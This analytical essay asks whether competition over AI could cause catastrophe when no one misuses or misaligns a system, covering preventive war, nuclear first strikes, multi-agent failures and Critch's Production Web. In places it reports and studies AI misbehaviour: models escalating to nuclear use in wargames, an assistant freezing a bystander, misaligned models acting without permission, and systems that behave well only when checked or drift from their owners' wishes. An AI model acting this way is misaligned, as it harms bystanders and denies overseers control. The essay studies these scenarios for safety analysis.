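Some writers hope the threat of attack could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, describe mutually assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name comes from mutually assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would attack if both were sure to be ruined. As Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) summarise the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, if a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals respond with preventive sabotage. This could range from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. A state that expects such a response has little to gain from the bid. In the example, A no longer needs to trust B's promises, because A can stop B from getting stronger.

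*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* raises severe objections to threatening attacks on a rival's AI projects. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A state that reached superintelligence quickly enough could block the attack. Both sides would also have threatened to go to war over ambiguous evidence. Brundage partly answers the threshold objection by proposing to threaten force only in extreme cases, against states that break safety and security standards set in advance, so that everyone knows what would provoke an attack.

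Karl Mueller of RAND points out in the same collection that there are cheaper methods, including hacking, assassination, and sabotage so subtle that the victim can't tell whom to retaliate against, which makes it hard to deter. Such attacks may cost so little that they are worth trying even with a small chance of success. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a game. If they play it only once, mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes the growing risks that both countries share, such as misalignment or the spread of dangerous systems.

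Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend nearly the opposite of MAIM. Drawing on the Cold War developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry, they want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack. Burdette and Demelash likewise favour hardened, dispersed data centres with spare capacity. Resilience corresponds to the third row of the table, where A waits because its chance of winning today has dropped from 0.7 to 0.55. It conflicts with MAIM because sabotage can deter only while AI projects are easy to damage.

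Sabotage alone would fall far short of a catastrophe, because wrecking data centres does not kill 100 million people. A conflict over AI would have to grow into something like a nuclear war to do that, and fear of nuclear war is one of the main reasons great powers don't attack each other. In the example, A waits if its losses from war would exceed 0.4, and its losses from a nuclear exchange would be far larger than both prizes together. So the most likely attacks seem small, and leaders have strong reasons to avoid a war that would kill 100 million people, unless AI also weakens nuclear deterrence.

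### Finding the hidden missiles

Nuclear deterrence works only if each side could still hit back after a surprise attack. Strategists call this a secure second strike, and states protect it mainly by hiding weapons in submarines or on mobile launchers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how AI might undermine it by improving the collection and processing of data, which could let a state track missiles, submarines and command systems that used to be safe. In a crisis, its rival would be unsure whether its own weapons would survive an attack, and might use them while it still could. The first state could anticipate this, which would give it a reason to fire first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts technology that makes striking first look safe among the kinds of invention that could devastate civilisation.

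A hypothetical example shows how AI could increase the pressure to strike first. Suppose a state would suffer 100 units of damage if its rival struck first, and 90 if it struck first itself, because the rival would retaliate with hidden weapons that survived. The state does better by striking only if it is more than 90 percent sure that the rival is about to attack. If AI finds most of the hidden weapons, striking first might bring only 30 units of damage, and the state needs to be only just over 30 percent sure. The rival can make the same calculation, so each side's fear of an attack gives the other more reason to fear one.

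Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the mere impression that a state has this ability could be enough. Its rivals would then have to take ambiguous signs of an attack more seriously and keep their forces closer to launch. Autonomous weapons could make this worse by attacking command centres very quickly. So could AI that takes over military decisions, although that raises the separate problem of automated escalation. The scenario described here does not require a machine to launch anything. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* similarly distinguishes the risk of machines starting a war from the risk of humans doing so, and is optimistic only about the first.

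Fearon doubts that AI could make a disarming first strike reliable. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of pieces of hardware would have to work on the first attempt, and nobody can rehearse the attack, so Fearon cannot see how even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender can also make the attack harder by using decoys or moving its weapons. Fearon passes on a suggestion to put missile submarines in inland waters such as Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Qinghai Lake, where the forces that hunt them could not reach. Russia already seems to be adapting, since worries about American missile defences apparently contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo.

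This argument is strong because much of it does not depend on how capable AI becomes. Simulations might help an attacker, but nobody could check them against a real nuclear war. The argument is less reassuring about a crisis. Fearon thinks leaders are unlikely to plan a first strike in cold blood, but sees a greater risk from "reciprocal fears in an intense crisis or nascent war". In the calculation above, a leader could have reason to strike first even if it looked dangerous, as long as waiting looked worse.

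The countermeasures would also take time, and some of them are frightening. Fearon expects that a state facing a near-perfect missile defence might consider smuggling small nuclear bombs into its rival's territory. That might restore deterrence, but if the rival found one, the discovery could start the crisis that everybody wanted to avoid.

### Could anyone tell that a lead was decisive?

If nuclear deterrence holds, there is also less reason for preventive war, because a rival's lead in AI is less threatening. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7 percent as many people as the United States, but is very hard to invade because it has nuclear weapons. He compares conflict between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids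 by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome may win even if its rival is far richer. An AI boom would therefore not let one nuclear power conquer another, though it might help one seize less important territory.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead in AI would let a state dominate its rival. They suggest that domination might require AI at capability level 30 while the rival was at level 15. Such a gap would be hard to open because the rival could steal the leader's technology. When they wrote in 2025, experts generally rated AI companies' security at two or three on a five-point scale, and only level five would keep out the most capable governments.

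But leaders act on what they believe, as Mueller emphasises, and they might believe in a decisive lead that does not exist. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran exercises in which participants responded to a national security crisis involving AI. Those who thought the first state to build AGI would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma here for people who advise governments, since convincing leaders that AI will be extremely powerful might make them more likely to attack. He thinks most people would say it is crazy not to tell them, but he doesn't think that settles the matter.

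China's leaders may not be convinced. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, though it also says that China will watch American AI closely and that American security is probably too weak to stop it. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies get there first, copy their work, and use it more effectively. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private company. In either case they would have much less reason to attack.

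It is harder to say whether uncertainty about who is ahead makes war more or less likely. A cautious government will not start a war over a lead it can't measure. But Kreps thinks uncertainty is the main danger. Satellites can help to count missiles, but much of the progress in AI is hidden in private code, data and computers, and a state that cannot tell what its rival has will often assume the worst. She would therefore prefer AGI to arrive quickly, as long as states could follow each other's progress, because this would shorten the period of confusion. But if AGI turned out to be decisive, its quick arrival would cause the sudden shift in power that makes A fight in the example, so openness looks safer than speed.

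### Barak's mixture of pressures

War could also come from several pressures that are each too weak to cause it alone. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, described one such path in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 post on the blog Windows on Theory. He is optimistic overall, but thinks that if AI turns out badly for humanity, the most likely explanation is a "hot mess" of causes.

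In his outline, people blame AI for job losses, and opposition to it slows the building of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their most profitable customers. A terrorist group then uses AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack, and the US government panics and stops the general release of new models. From then on, only the laboratories and the national security agencies have the best AI. Rumours spread about what it can do, partly because one or two misaligned models act in the outside world without permission. China stops publishing its models and starts its own secret programme, and the two countries compete much as the United States and the Soviet Union did over the hydrogen bomb. Eventually one of them believes its AI and robots have given it a large but temporary advantage, and it attacks.

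Barak also mentions the more direct danger that nuclear powers afraid of losing their edge might use their weapons before AI makes defences too good. Such a preventive war could start even if missile defences are as implausible as Fearon thinks, as long as a nuclear power believed they were likely.

Barak's main story doesn't show competition alone causing a catastrophe, because it includes a terrorist who misuses AI and models that act without permission. But the ending doesn't depend on either. Governments have other reasons to keep powerful AI secret, and a spy could reveal a rival's progress just as well as a misbehaving model. Without the terrorist or the misbehaving models, there would still be two frightened countries, one with an advantage that is about to run out. Barak compares the story to the First World War, in which nobody intended a four-year global conflict. Some governments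 may have intended a shorter war, though, and a state that strikes because it is briefly ahead might also intend one.

### Is a feared misuse a misuse?

Preventive war and a first strike in a crisis could both happen even if every AI system does what its operator intends. Better systems might even increase the danger, since a rival's lead is more frightening if its AI is reliable, and hidden submarines are easier to find if the sensors work. Neither disaster would happen without the competition. A and B needed an agreement that both could rely on, but they could not make one.

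The remaining condition is that nobody means harm. A preventive war can meet this condition even if the attacker fears that its rival will use AI to dominate it. That feared misuse should not count as misuse, because the rival has not committed it and may never do so. If the rival's leaders are entirely peaceful but cannot prove it, the attacker sees the same evidence it would see if they were planning a conquest, and attacks anyway. The war therefore does not depend on anyone's malice. If the rival really was planning a conquest, the war does not meet the condition.

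The attacker is a harder case, because it kills people deliberately. On the strict reading of "means harm", that alone rules out both scenarios, and an attacker that used AI to find its targets also misused AI. On the looser reading, which excuses a strike made out of honest fear, the answer depends on what the attacker feared. Mueller notes that a pre-emptive war, which a state starts in order to strike before its enemy does, may be legal, while a preventive war usually is not. A government that fires because it thinks enemy missiles are about to launch has a much better claim to mean no harm than one that attacks over what a rival might do in ten years. A state that attacks to keep a monopoly on AGI has the weakest claim, because its fear is hard to separate from its wish to stay dominant. Burdette and Demelash consider this the likelier kind of preventive war.

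The most plausible route to a catastrophe probably combines the two kinds of fear. In this scenario, one state sabotages another's data centres to slow it down, at a time when AI has left both unsure whether their nuclear weapons would survive an attack. Each then mistakes the other's alarm for preparation to strike. Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike matter less here, because neither side needs to be confident of success. The scenario passes the test only on the looser reading, and all the analysts' reasons for thinking war unlikely still apply.

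## Could AI systems that each follow their instructions cause a disaster together?

A preventive war needs a leader who decides to attack, but other disasters might not need such a decision, because automated systems can respond to one another in ways that none of their owners chose. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts these failures by what the systems are trying to do. Systems with the same goal may fail to coordinate. Systems with different goals may end up in conflict, which the report defines broadly as any outcome that could have been better for one side without being worse for another. Systems that ought to compete may instead collude at other people's expense.

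Hammond and colleagues tested coordination by training two copies of GPT-3.5 on the driving rules of different countries. One learned to pull over to the right for an ambulance, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes before this training and in 31 of 40 afterwards, although each was following the rules it had learned. A shared rule or a quick exchange of messages would have solved the problem. They expect such failures to become rarer as AI improves, but conflict and collusion may get worse, because more capable systems are better at pursuing the goals that cause them.

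### The Flash Crash

The standard example of fast systems amplifying each other's effects is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. US share indices had already lost about 4 percent that day when they dropped another 5 or 6 percent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. According to the joint report of the US securities and commodities regulators, an investment firm had started an automated program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm had set the program to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

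High-frequency traders, whose software buys and resells within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and began trading them among themselves. This raised trading volume, so the program sold faster, which pushed the price down further. In one 14-second stretch, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Futures prices stopped falling after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds.

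Every program in this account did roughly what its owner set it to do. But the crash is a doubtful example of harm without a failing system, because a selling program that took account of the price would have done much less damage. Malice may also have played a part. In 2015 US authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and said these had contributed to the crash. Economists disagree about how much they mattered.

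The crash was also far from a catastrophe. Prices mostly recovered the same afternoon, and a five-second pause in trading was enough to break the feedback loop. Two countries at war would have no exchange to impose a pause, so the same kind of feedback could do far more harm.

### Prices that nobody agreed on

Systems can also settle into a pattern that benefits their owners and harms everyone else. In a 2020 experiment, the economist Emilio Calvano and three co-authors let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program tried out prices and gradually came to favour the most profitable ones. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they typically earned 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. When the experimenters forced one program to cut its price, the other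 cut its price too, and then both slowly raised them again. Human cartels use the same kind of punishment to stop members from undercutting each other.

Something similar may have happened at German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing algorithms from 2017 onwards. Hammond and colleagues report that margins over the wholesale price rose by 28 percent in places with two competing stations. The rise depended on both stations using an algorithm, which suggests that it came from the interaction between the algorithms and not from one station's better software.

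These cases show that systems can each follow their instructions and together produce an outcome that none of their owners ordered. But they are not evidence that racing causes catastrophe. The harm to drivers was financial rather than fatal, and it happened because the stations competed too little. A single owner of both stations would probably have charged at least as much.

Overuse of a shared resource is a better example. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 benchmark in which groups of AI agents fished in the same lake, grazed animals on the same pasture or managed industrial pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 language models prevented the resource from collapsing in only 54 percent of cases. In related experiments, when one agent began to take too much, the others often took more as well.

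It is hard to say whether a better system would have saved the lake. A group of wiser agents would have fished less, but a single wise agent among greedy ones might have reduced its own catch without saving the lake. If so, replacing that agent with a better one would not help, and the fault would lie in the competition. However, the agents in the benchmark were much weaker than today's models, and the lake was simulated.

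### Helping one person at another's expense

A loyal assistant can also harm someone without any rival system. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies this on a five-by-five grid. Two simulated people, a user and a bystander, walk towards goals that move to a new square whenever someone reaches them. Boxes and walls get in the way, and an AI assistant moves the boxes to help the user. The researchers trained some assistants to give the user as much influence as possible over where the user ended up, and others to infer the user's current goal and help with that. They gave neither type any instructions about the bystander.

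The measure of influence, called empowerment, is how much information a person's next three moves carry about the situation that follows. If every choice leads to the same place, it is zero. Yang and colleagues say that an assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander has less influence than with an assistant that acts at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four types of assistant, and found disempowerment in the following shares of them:

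| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's influence | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The harm took several forms. One assistant stayed on the bystander's goal, and another left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. Yang and colleagues suspect that the 96 percent figure comes from assistants that treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to remove that interference. The assistants trained to increase the user's influence already expected the bystander to move at random, so they had less reason to freeze the bystander.

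Changing the assistant's objective therefore made a large difference, even with the same layouts and abilities. Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that valued both people's influence equally, testing it on 106 layouts in which the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander. It increased the bystander's influence in 52 percent of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Competition might matter here, because someone trying to beat a rival has a reason to prefer the assistant that ignores everyone else.

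The study did not test that, though, because it had one assistant and the bystander was not the user's rival. Any measurable loss of influence could count, however small, so the percentages show how common the effect was but not how severe. Yang and colleagues connect their finding to the idea that human influence could gradually erode across a whole society, but an experiment on a grid of 25 squares can't show whether many small losses would add up that way.

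### Language models in simulated crises

Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which AI agents controlled eight nations in a war simulation. All five models tested showed some escalation, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available. In another 2024 study, language models playing a crisis between the United States and China were significantly more aggressive than human national security experts.

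*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used a much longer and more detailed simulation. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced an intention. They then chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and could choose a different action from the one they had announced. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

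In 95 percent of the games, both sides at least made nuclear threats or put their forces on alert. Claude crossed the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When the models backed off, they only reduced the violence. Payne also found that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and that conflict sped up when each side found the other credible.

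All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because simulated accidents pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so some of the difference may be due to the scenarios themselves.

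These results are evidence that models can escalate in a crisis without anyone asking for a war, but weak evidence about what an AI adviser would do for a real government. The models were playing leaders in a game with a winner, no lives depended on their choices, and they had no superior to obey or ignore. Developers have also released much more capable models since. A government could reject an adviser's recommendation, so the worrying case is one in which people have given up that power. US legislators have proposed requiring human oversight of nuclear decisions.

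### Two stories of an automated war

The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story called "Flash War" in his 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Countries A and B each develop AI that monitors the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. Each sets its system to respond to an apparent attack by annihilating the enemy and its allies. Then A's system malfunctions and triggers a war that kills everyone.

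In a variation, people stay in charge of the retaliation but have public orders to carry it out if the system reports an attack. The system gives a false report, and the story ends the same way. This illustrates what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to reach the same result no matter who carries out each step. Replacing the machine with a person does not help much while both countries deter threats with threats. Critch accepts that one could call the war an accident and that more reliable detection would make it less likely, but also considers the distrust between the countries an essential cause.

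The story still fails the competition-only test because a working detector would have prevented the war. The military story of Hendrycks and colleagues fails for the same reason. Critch also mentions a slower war without a malfunction, in which both sides reluctantly build more and more autonomous robots until nobody is left. But those robots target enemy citizens as well as leaders, so it is hard to argue that no one means harm.

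In the comments on the post, Carl Shulman, who has long written about AI risk, doubted that disasters like Critch's could easily happen without an extreme failure to align AI systems with their own users. Another commenter replied with a version of the war in which the systems are mostly loyal. Leaders hand over most military decisions to AI, wrongly believing it is extremely good at making them. The systems commit themselves to automatic retaliation, tell their leaders, and persuade them in good faith that this is the best strategy and will not lead to catastrophe. When something triggers the commitments, the war moves too fast for the leaders to step in, or they decide that leaving it to the AI is still their best hope. The systems bargain badly and neither side knows how determined the other is, so the war continues until humanity is extinct or cannot recover.

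Automatic retaliation by a loyal AI system can help its own side by making threats more credible. An enemy may doubt that a human leader would carry out a terrible threat, but it has less reason to doubt that a machine would. Payne cites experimental work suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. Reduced control is also dangerous, because the side that made the threat may be unable to withdraw it.

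### Would such a system see the war coming?

Shulman found it implausible that leaders would hand over power so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. He argued that an AI capable enough to control nuclear weapons on a hair trigger should be reasonably good at forecasting the risk of disaster. He accepted that bargaining problems might still lead to mutual destruction, but thought that on average this should not surprise leaders, because the AI should be giving them calibrated forecasts, in which events rated at 10 percent happen about one time in ten.

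The other commenter was less confident that leaders would choose their systems so well. Leaders might see AI outperform people in many fields and assume that it does so in this one too, especially if competition leaves little time to check. Governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. The commenter also suggested that leaders might judge their systems correctly only if researchers had already made good progress on getting AI systems to cooperate and had realistic simulations to test them in.

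Payne's experiment gives this reply some support. In the open-ended games, Claude's predictions of its opponent's moves were off by an average of only 85 points on a scale that runs up to 1,000. Under a deadline, Claude badly misjudged GPT-5.2. One turn before the end of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory and mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated to a strategic nuclear threat and won. Gemini made a similar mistake after noting that its opponent's empty threats might conceal a real one. A government that had tested these models mainly in calmer conditions would have trusted them too much.

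Recognizing that they might be wrong did not help the models much either. In one game Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of further escalation, and in the same turn it threatened a strategic nuclear strike. But the models in the experiment were not deciding whether they should be put in charge. Shulman's argument concerns much more capable systems, which leaders would presumably question at length before giving them control of nuclear weapons. He is probably right that the scenario requires an unusual combination of great power and poor judgement. Competition makes that combination somewhat more likely, because it gives leaders a reason to hand over power early.

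### Is bad bargaining a mistake?

The war between loyal systems would not happen without the rivalry, and the leaders on both sides hope never to carry out their threats. The remaining condition is that every system does what its operator intends. The systems are intent-aligned, since they try to serve their leaders and hide nothing from them. Someone who thinks intent alignment is enough will say the story meets this condition too.

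But the war also fits Shah and colleagues' definition of a mistake, because the systems wrongly believe their commitments will not lead to catastrophe, and they are wrong because they are bad at bargaining. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* similarly treats incompetence as the mark of an accident. The AI's poor bargaining counts against the story because a better negotiator might well have avoided the war. The leaders' excessive trust in their AI would not count against it, just as the Uber engineers' misjudgement does not. So the story as told passes on the lenient reading but fails on the more useful one.

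The story also includes a second cause, which better judgement might not remove. Neither side knows how determined the other is. Suppose that countries A and B both sincerely claim a territory worth 1, and B announces that its systems will go to war automatically unless it gets half. A cannot tell whether B is bluffing. If A gives in, it keeps 0.5. If A refuses, it keeps 1 if B was bluffing, but if the threat is real, the result is a war that A values at −9.

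Refusing is the better choice for A if the chance that the threat is real is below 5 percent. An AI that correctly estimates the chance at 4 percent would advise A to refuse, because refusing is worth 0.96 × 1 − 0.04 × 9 = 0.6. War would follow in one case out of 25, and if the two countries went through 20 such crises, the chance of at least one war would be about 56 percent. A better system with the same information would give the same advice, so the war would not result from a mistake by the AI.

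This version is closer to passing, but it changes the story in two ways. First, the AI's caution depends on how bad the war would be. If A valued the war at −99, refusing would make sense only if the threat had less than a 0.5 percent chance of being real. A war that killed 100 million people would be far worse than losing half a territory, so a competent and loyal system should rarely recommend the risk. Second, the AI would have told the leaders about the risk. They would then have accepted the gamble, and Shulman would be right that the war shouldn't come as a surprise.

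AI might also reduce the uncertainty. Hammond and colleagues point out that advanced systems may be able to make commitments that others can check, or let other systems inspect them, although most results so far are theoretical. If A could confirm that B's threat was real, A would give in and there would be no war. But this would also reward whichever side committed first. If both sides rushed to commit before either could see the other's commitment, neither could back down.

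## Could economic competition take control away from everyone?

Some writers think economic competition could do as much damage as a war between automated armies without anyone noticing a crisis, because every company involved would only be trying to stay in business. The best-known version of this argument is the Production Web, a set of stories in Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which also contains "Flash War".

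### The Production Web

The story begins with technology companies selling a "management assistant", software that reads a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can direct their staff and settle conflicts between colleagues without them. The software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at many levels, including some chief executives. Companies that keep people in charge fall behind, so they automate too.

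The most automated firms negotiate fastest, so they trade more and more with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities join with robot manufacturers that can build almost anything, until the group needs no outside suppliers. One firm adapts the assistant to write software, including improvements to itself. Within a few years machines replace nearly all the human workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

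For a while, people get many goods at very low prices. The companies find banks too slow and switch to purely digital currencies, so regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Lawsuits fail because antitrust cases depend on showing harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are working against people's long-term interests, the factories are well defended and supply most of what people need, so nobody can shut them down. The companies then have no reason to please anyone. They gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, and humanity dies out.

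Critch retells the story with the roles changed, and every version ends the same way. In one, coding tools come before management tools. In another, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies. Those countries boom, and stricter ones have to follow or fall behind. Governments can then stop the companies only by fighting a civil war against them and everyone who depends on them.

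Critch compares this robust agent-agnostic process to a group walking to a restaurant. A walker who gets distracted soon catches up, and different people can lead without changing where the group ends up. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else may be easier than persuading one member. Critch argues that shutting down or repairing one company would likewise not be enough, because competition would push another into its place. He would therefore like to reduce the competitive pressure on all companies, while still trying to give each AI system a strong preference for human survival.

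Critch chose the ending of every retelling, so the retellings illustrate the idea but are not evidence that such a process is real. The important question is whether anything would push the world towards that ending once the companies had automated.

### When nobody needs people

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the economy, culture and the state have served people partly because they needed people. Firms needed workers, states needed taxpayers and soldiers, and stories and beliefs needed human minds to spread them. AI offers a more competitive alternative in almost all of these roles, including decision-making, art and companionship. As institutions depend less on people, they have less reason to look after them.

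No AI system has to seek power for this to happen. The changes can also reinforce one another, because wealth shapes culture and politics, and culture affects what people buy and vote for. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and politics, and that the loss could be effectively irreversible.

David Duvenaud, another of the authors and a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, explained the political part of the argument in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. In his view, democracy spread mainly because countries that educated their citizens and gave them a say built better armies and richer economies. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. If machines do the work and the fighting, many people may live on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. Groups would then compete for shares of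 a fixed sum, and perhaps 30 or 40 percent of the population would have time to protest all day. Duvenaud expects that any party in power would feel forced to restrict protest, whatever it had promised, and would no longer need to let people move freely to get to work.

He expects life to be comfortable at first, perhaps for a long time. The danger grows after the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or energy becomes scarce. A family living on an acre would then be using resources that could run millions of digital minds, and others might see the family as "criminally decadent".

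Culture could change in a way that has no real precedent. Until now, a belief system that killed people or stopped them from working also weakened the group that held it. Once machines do the work, a belief system hostile to human life could spread without weakening the group that holds it. Tom Davidson, a researcher who rejects much of the paper's argument, thinks this is a good point.

*Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from August 2026, objects that gradual scenarios like these assume uninterrupted technological progress. Duvenaud expects people to resist, but he also expects governments to suppress them.

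Competition is less clearly to blame. A single world government with very capable AI would need its citizens no more than two rival governments would, so people's loss of usefulness doesn't depend on a race. In Duvenaud's account of history, competition even helped people by rewarding countries that treated them well. It becomes a threat only if looking after people takes so many resources that those who do it lose to those who don't. An agreement between the rivals would then prevent the disaster, as the competition-only test requires.

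### Would a loyal company let its owners die?

The Production Web, as Critch wrote it, fails as an example of catastrophe without misuse or misalignment. In the story, people discover that the companies have been pursuing objectives "misaligned with preserving our long-term well-being and existence". Critch describes their true objectives as large, opaque networks of parameters that training happened to produce. A faster version fails even more clearly, because in it, automated organisations send lethal drones to encourage heads of state to cooperate.

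Critch did not intend the story to depend on AI systems that disobey their owners. In the comments on his post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano pressed him on how it could happen otherwise. Christiano agreed that a company with a loyal AI would automate fully, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could. But he argued that its shareholders could still decide how to spend the money it made. In his view, if the company was heading for disaster, a loyal AI chief executive would explain this to the board. If food and oxygen were running out, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to secure electricity for its factories.

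Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees, and that treating a number very close to 1 as exactly 1 is unsafe, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. In his scenario, an automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that its decisions match what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to carry on without them. The chief executive warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. The boards all wish the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law. Competition thus reduces alignment even though the owners approve every step.

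Christiano thought this was a central case of misalignment. Alignment researchers are trying to prevent a system that keeps its owners happy from day to day while "drifting further and further from what I really want." They are also trying to prevent one that behaves well only when someone can check, knowing that its other actions will lead to its owner's death. A loyal system could act quickly and still return its owner's property when asked.

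Another reader suggested that the disagreement might depend on how hard the check-ins are. If a small team could do them in a couple of days, the system is only slightly misaligned, and the pressure to skip them causes much of the harm. If they take a large fraction of the effort it took to train the system, it was badly misaligned from the start.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that checking will get harder as people lose the capacity to verify what AI does and rely more on AI to monitor itself. A model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) also supports Critch's idea of erosion. In the model, human control can favour genuinely aligned AI, but once the AI population "decouples" from that control, the type that reproduces fastest takes over. If that type is completely unaligned, alignment can disappear quickly, especially when many generations of AI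 pass in one human generation. However, selection can only spread a type that is already present or that something introduces, and people can counteract the erosion by continuing to reward aligned systems. The result doesn't help show that the Production Web would be a catastrophe without misalignment, because the systems that win are no longer doing what people want.

Christiano seems right about the ending. An AI that understands its board well enough to run a company would know, without a meeting, that the board members want to stay alive. A better system under the same competition would therefore have avoided the deaths, or at least tried hard to. Critch's account works better for smaller losses. If the AI openly warns the board that skipping meetings will lead to worse decisions, and the board accepts this, the AI has done its job. Many boards could make the same choice and end up with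 an economy that none of them wanted. For that economy to kill anyone, it would have to become far worse without the AI failing its owners.

### How quickly would careful owners fall behind?

Competition could still take control away from everyone if serving human beings were expensive. A company that spent part of its income on its owners would grow more slowly than one that reinvested everything, and would eventually matter very little. But Christiano calculated that if one owner saves 95 percent of their income and everyone else saves 99 percent, the owner's share of the world falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold.

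He gave no working, and the loss is actually smaller if everyone reinvests continuously. Suppose that all income comes from investments and everyone earns the same return. Wealth then grows at a rate proportional to the fraction saved, so when the economy grows by a factor of 10,000, the owner's wealth grows by

10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900

The owner keeps about 69 percent of the original share. The answer comes closer to Christiano's if people instead set aside 99 or 95 percent of their whole wealth each time the economy doubles. The owner's share then shrinks by roughly 4 percent in each of about 13.3 doublings, which leaves 58 percent of it. Continuous reinvestment therefore strengthens his point. Under it, the owner would still have nearly half the original share even if the economy grew another 10,000-fold.

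The same formula shows what happens to people who save less, when everyone else saves 99 percent:

| Owner saves | Growth in the owner's wealth | Share of the economy the owner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000-fold | 100% of the original share |
| 95% | 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 90% | 4,300-fold | 43% |
| 50% | 105-fold | 1% |
| 20% | 6-fold | 0.06% |

Someone who saves half their income becomes about a hundred times richer but loses almost all their relative influence. People could therefore lose control of the economy by spending freely, without becoming poor. Staying alive would cost much less than keeping control. Once the economy has grown 100-fold, keeping everyone at today's standard of living would take at most about 1 percent of its output, if the prices of what people need haven't risen relative to everything else.

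That condition may not hold in Duvenaud's later phase, when people and machines compete for land and energy. The calculation also applies only to people with investments. Others have no share to preserve and depend on wages, charity or the state.

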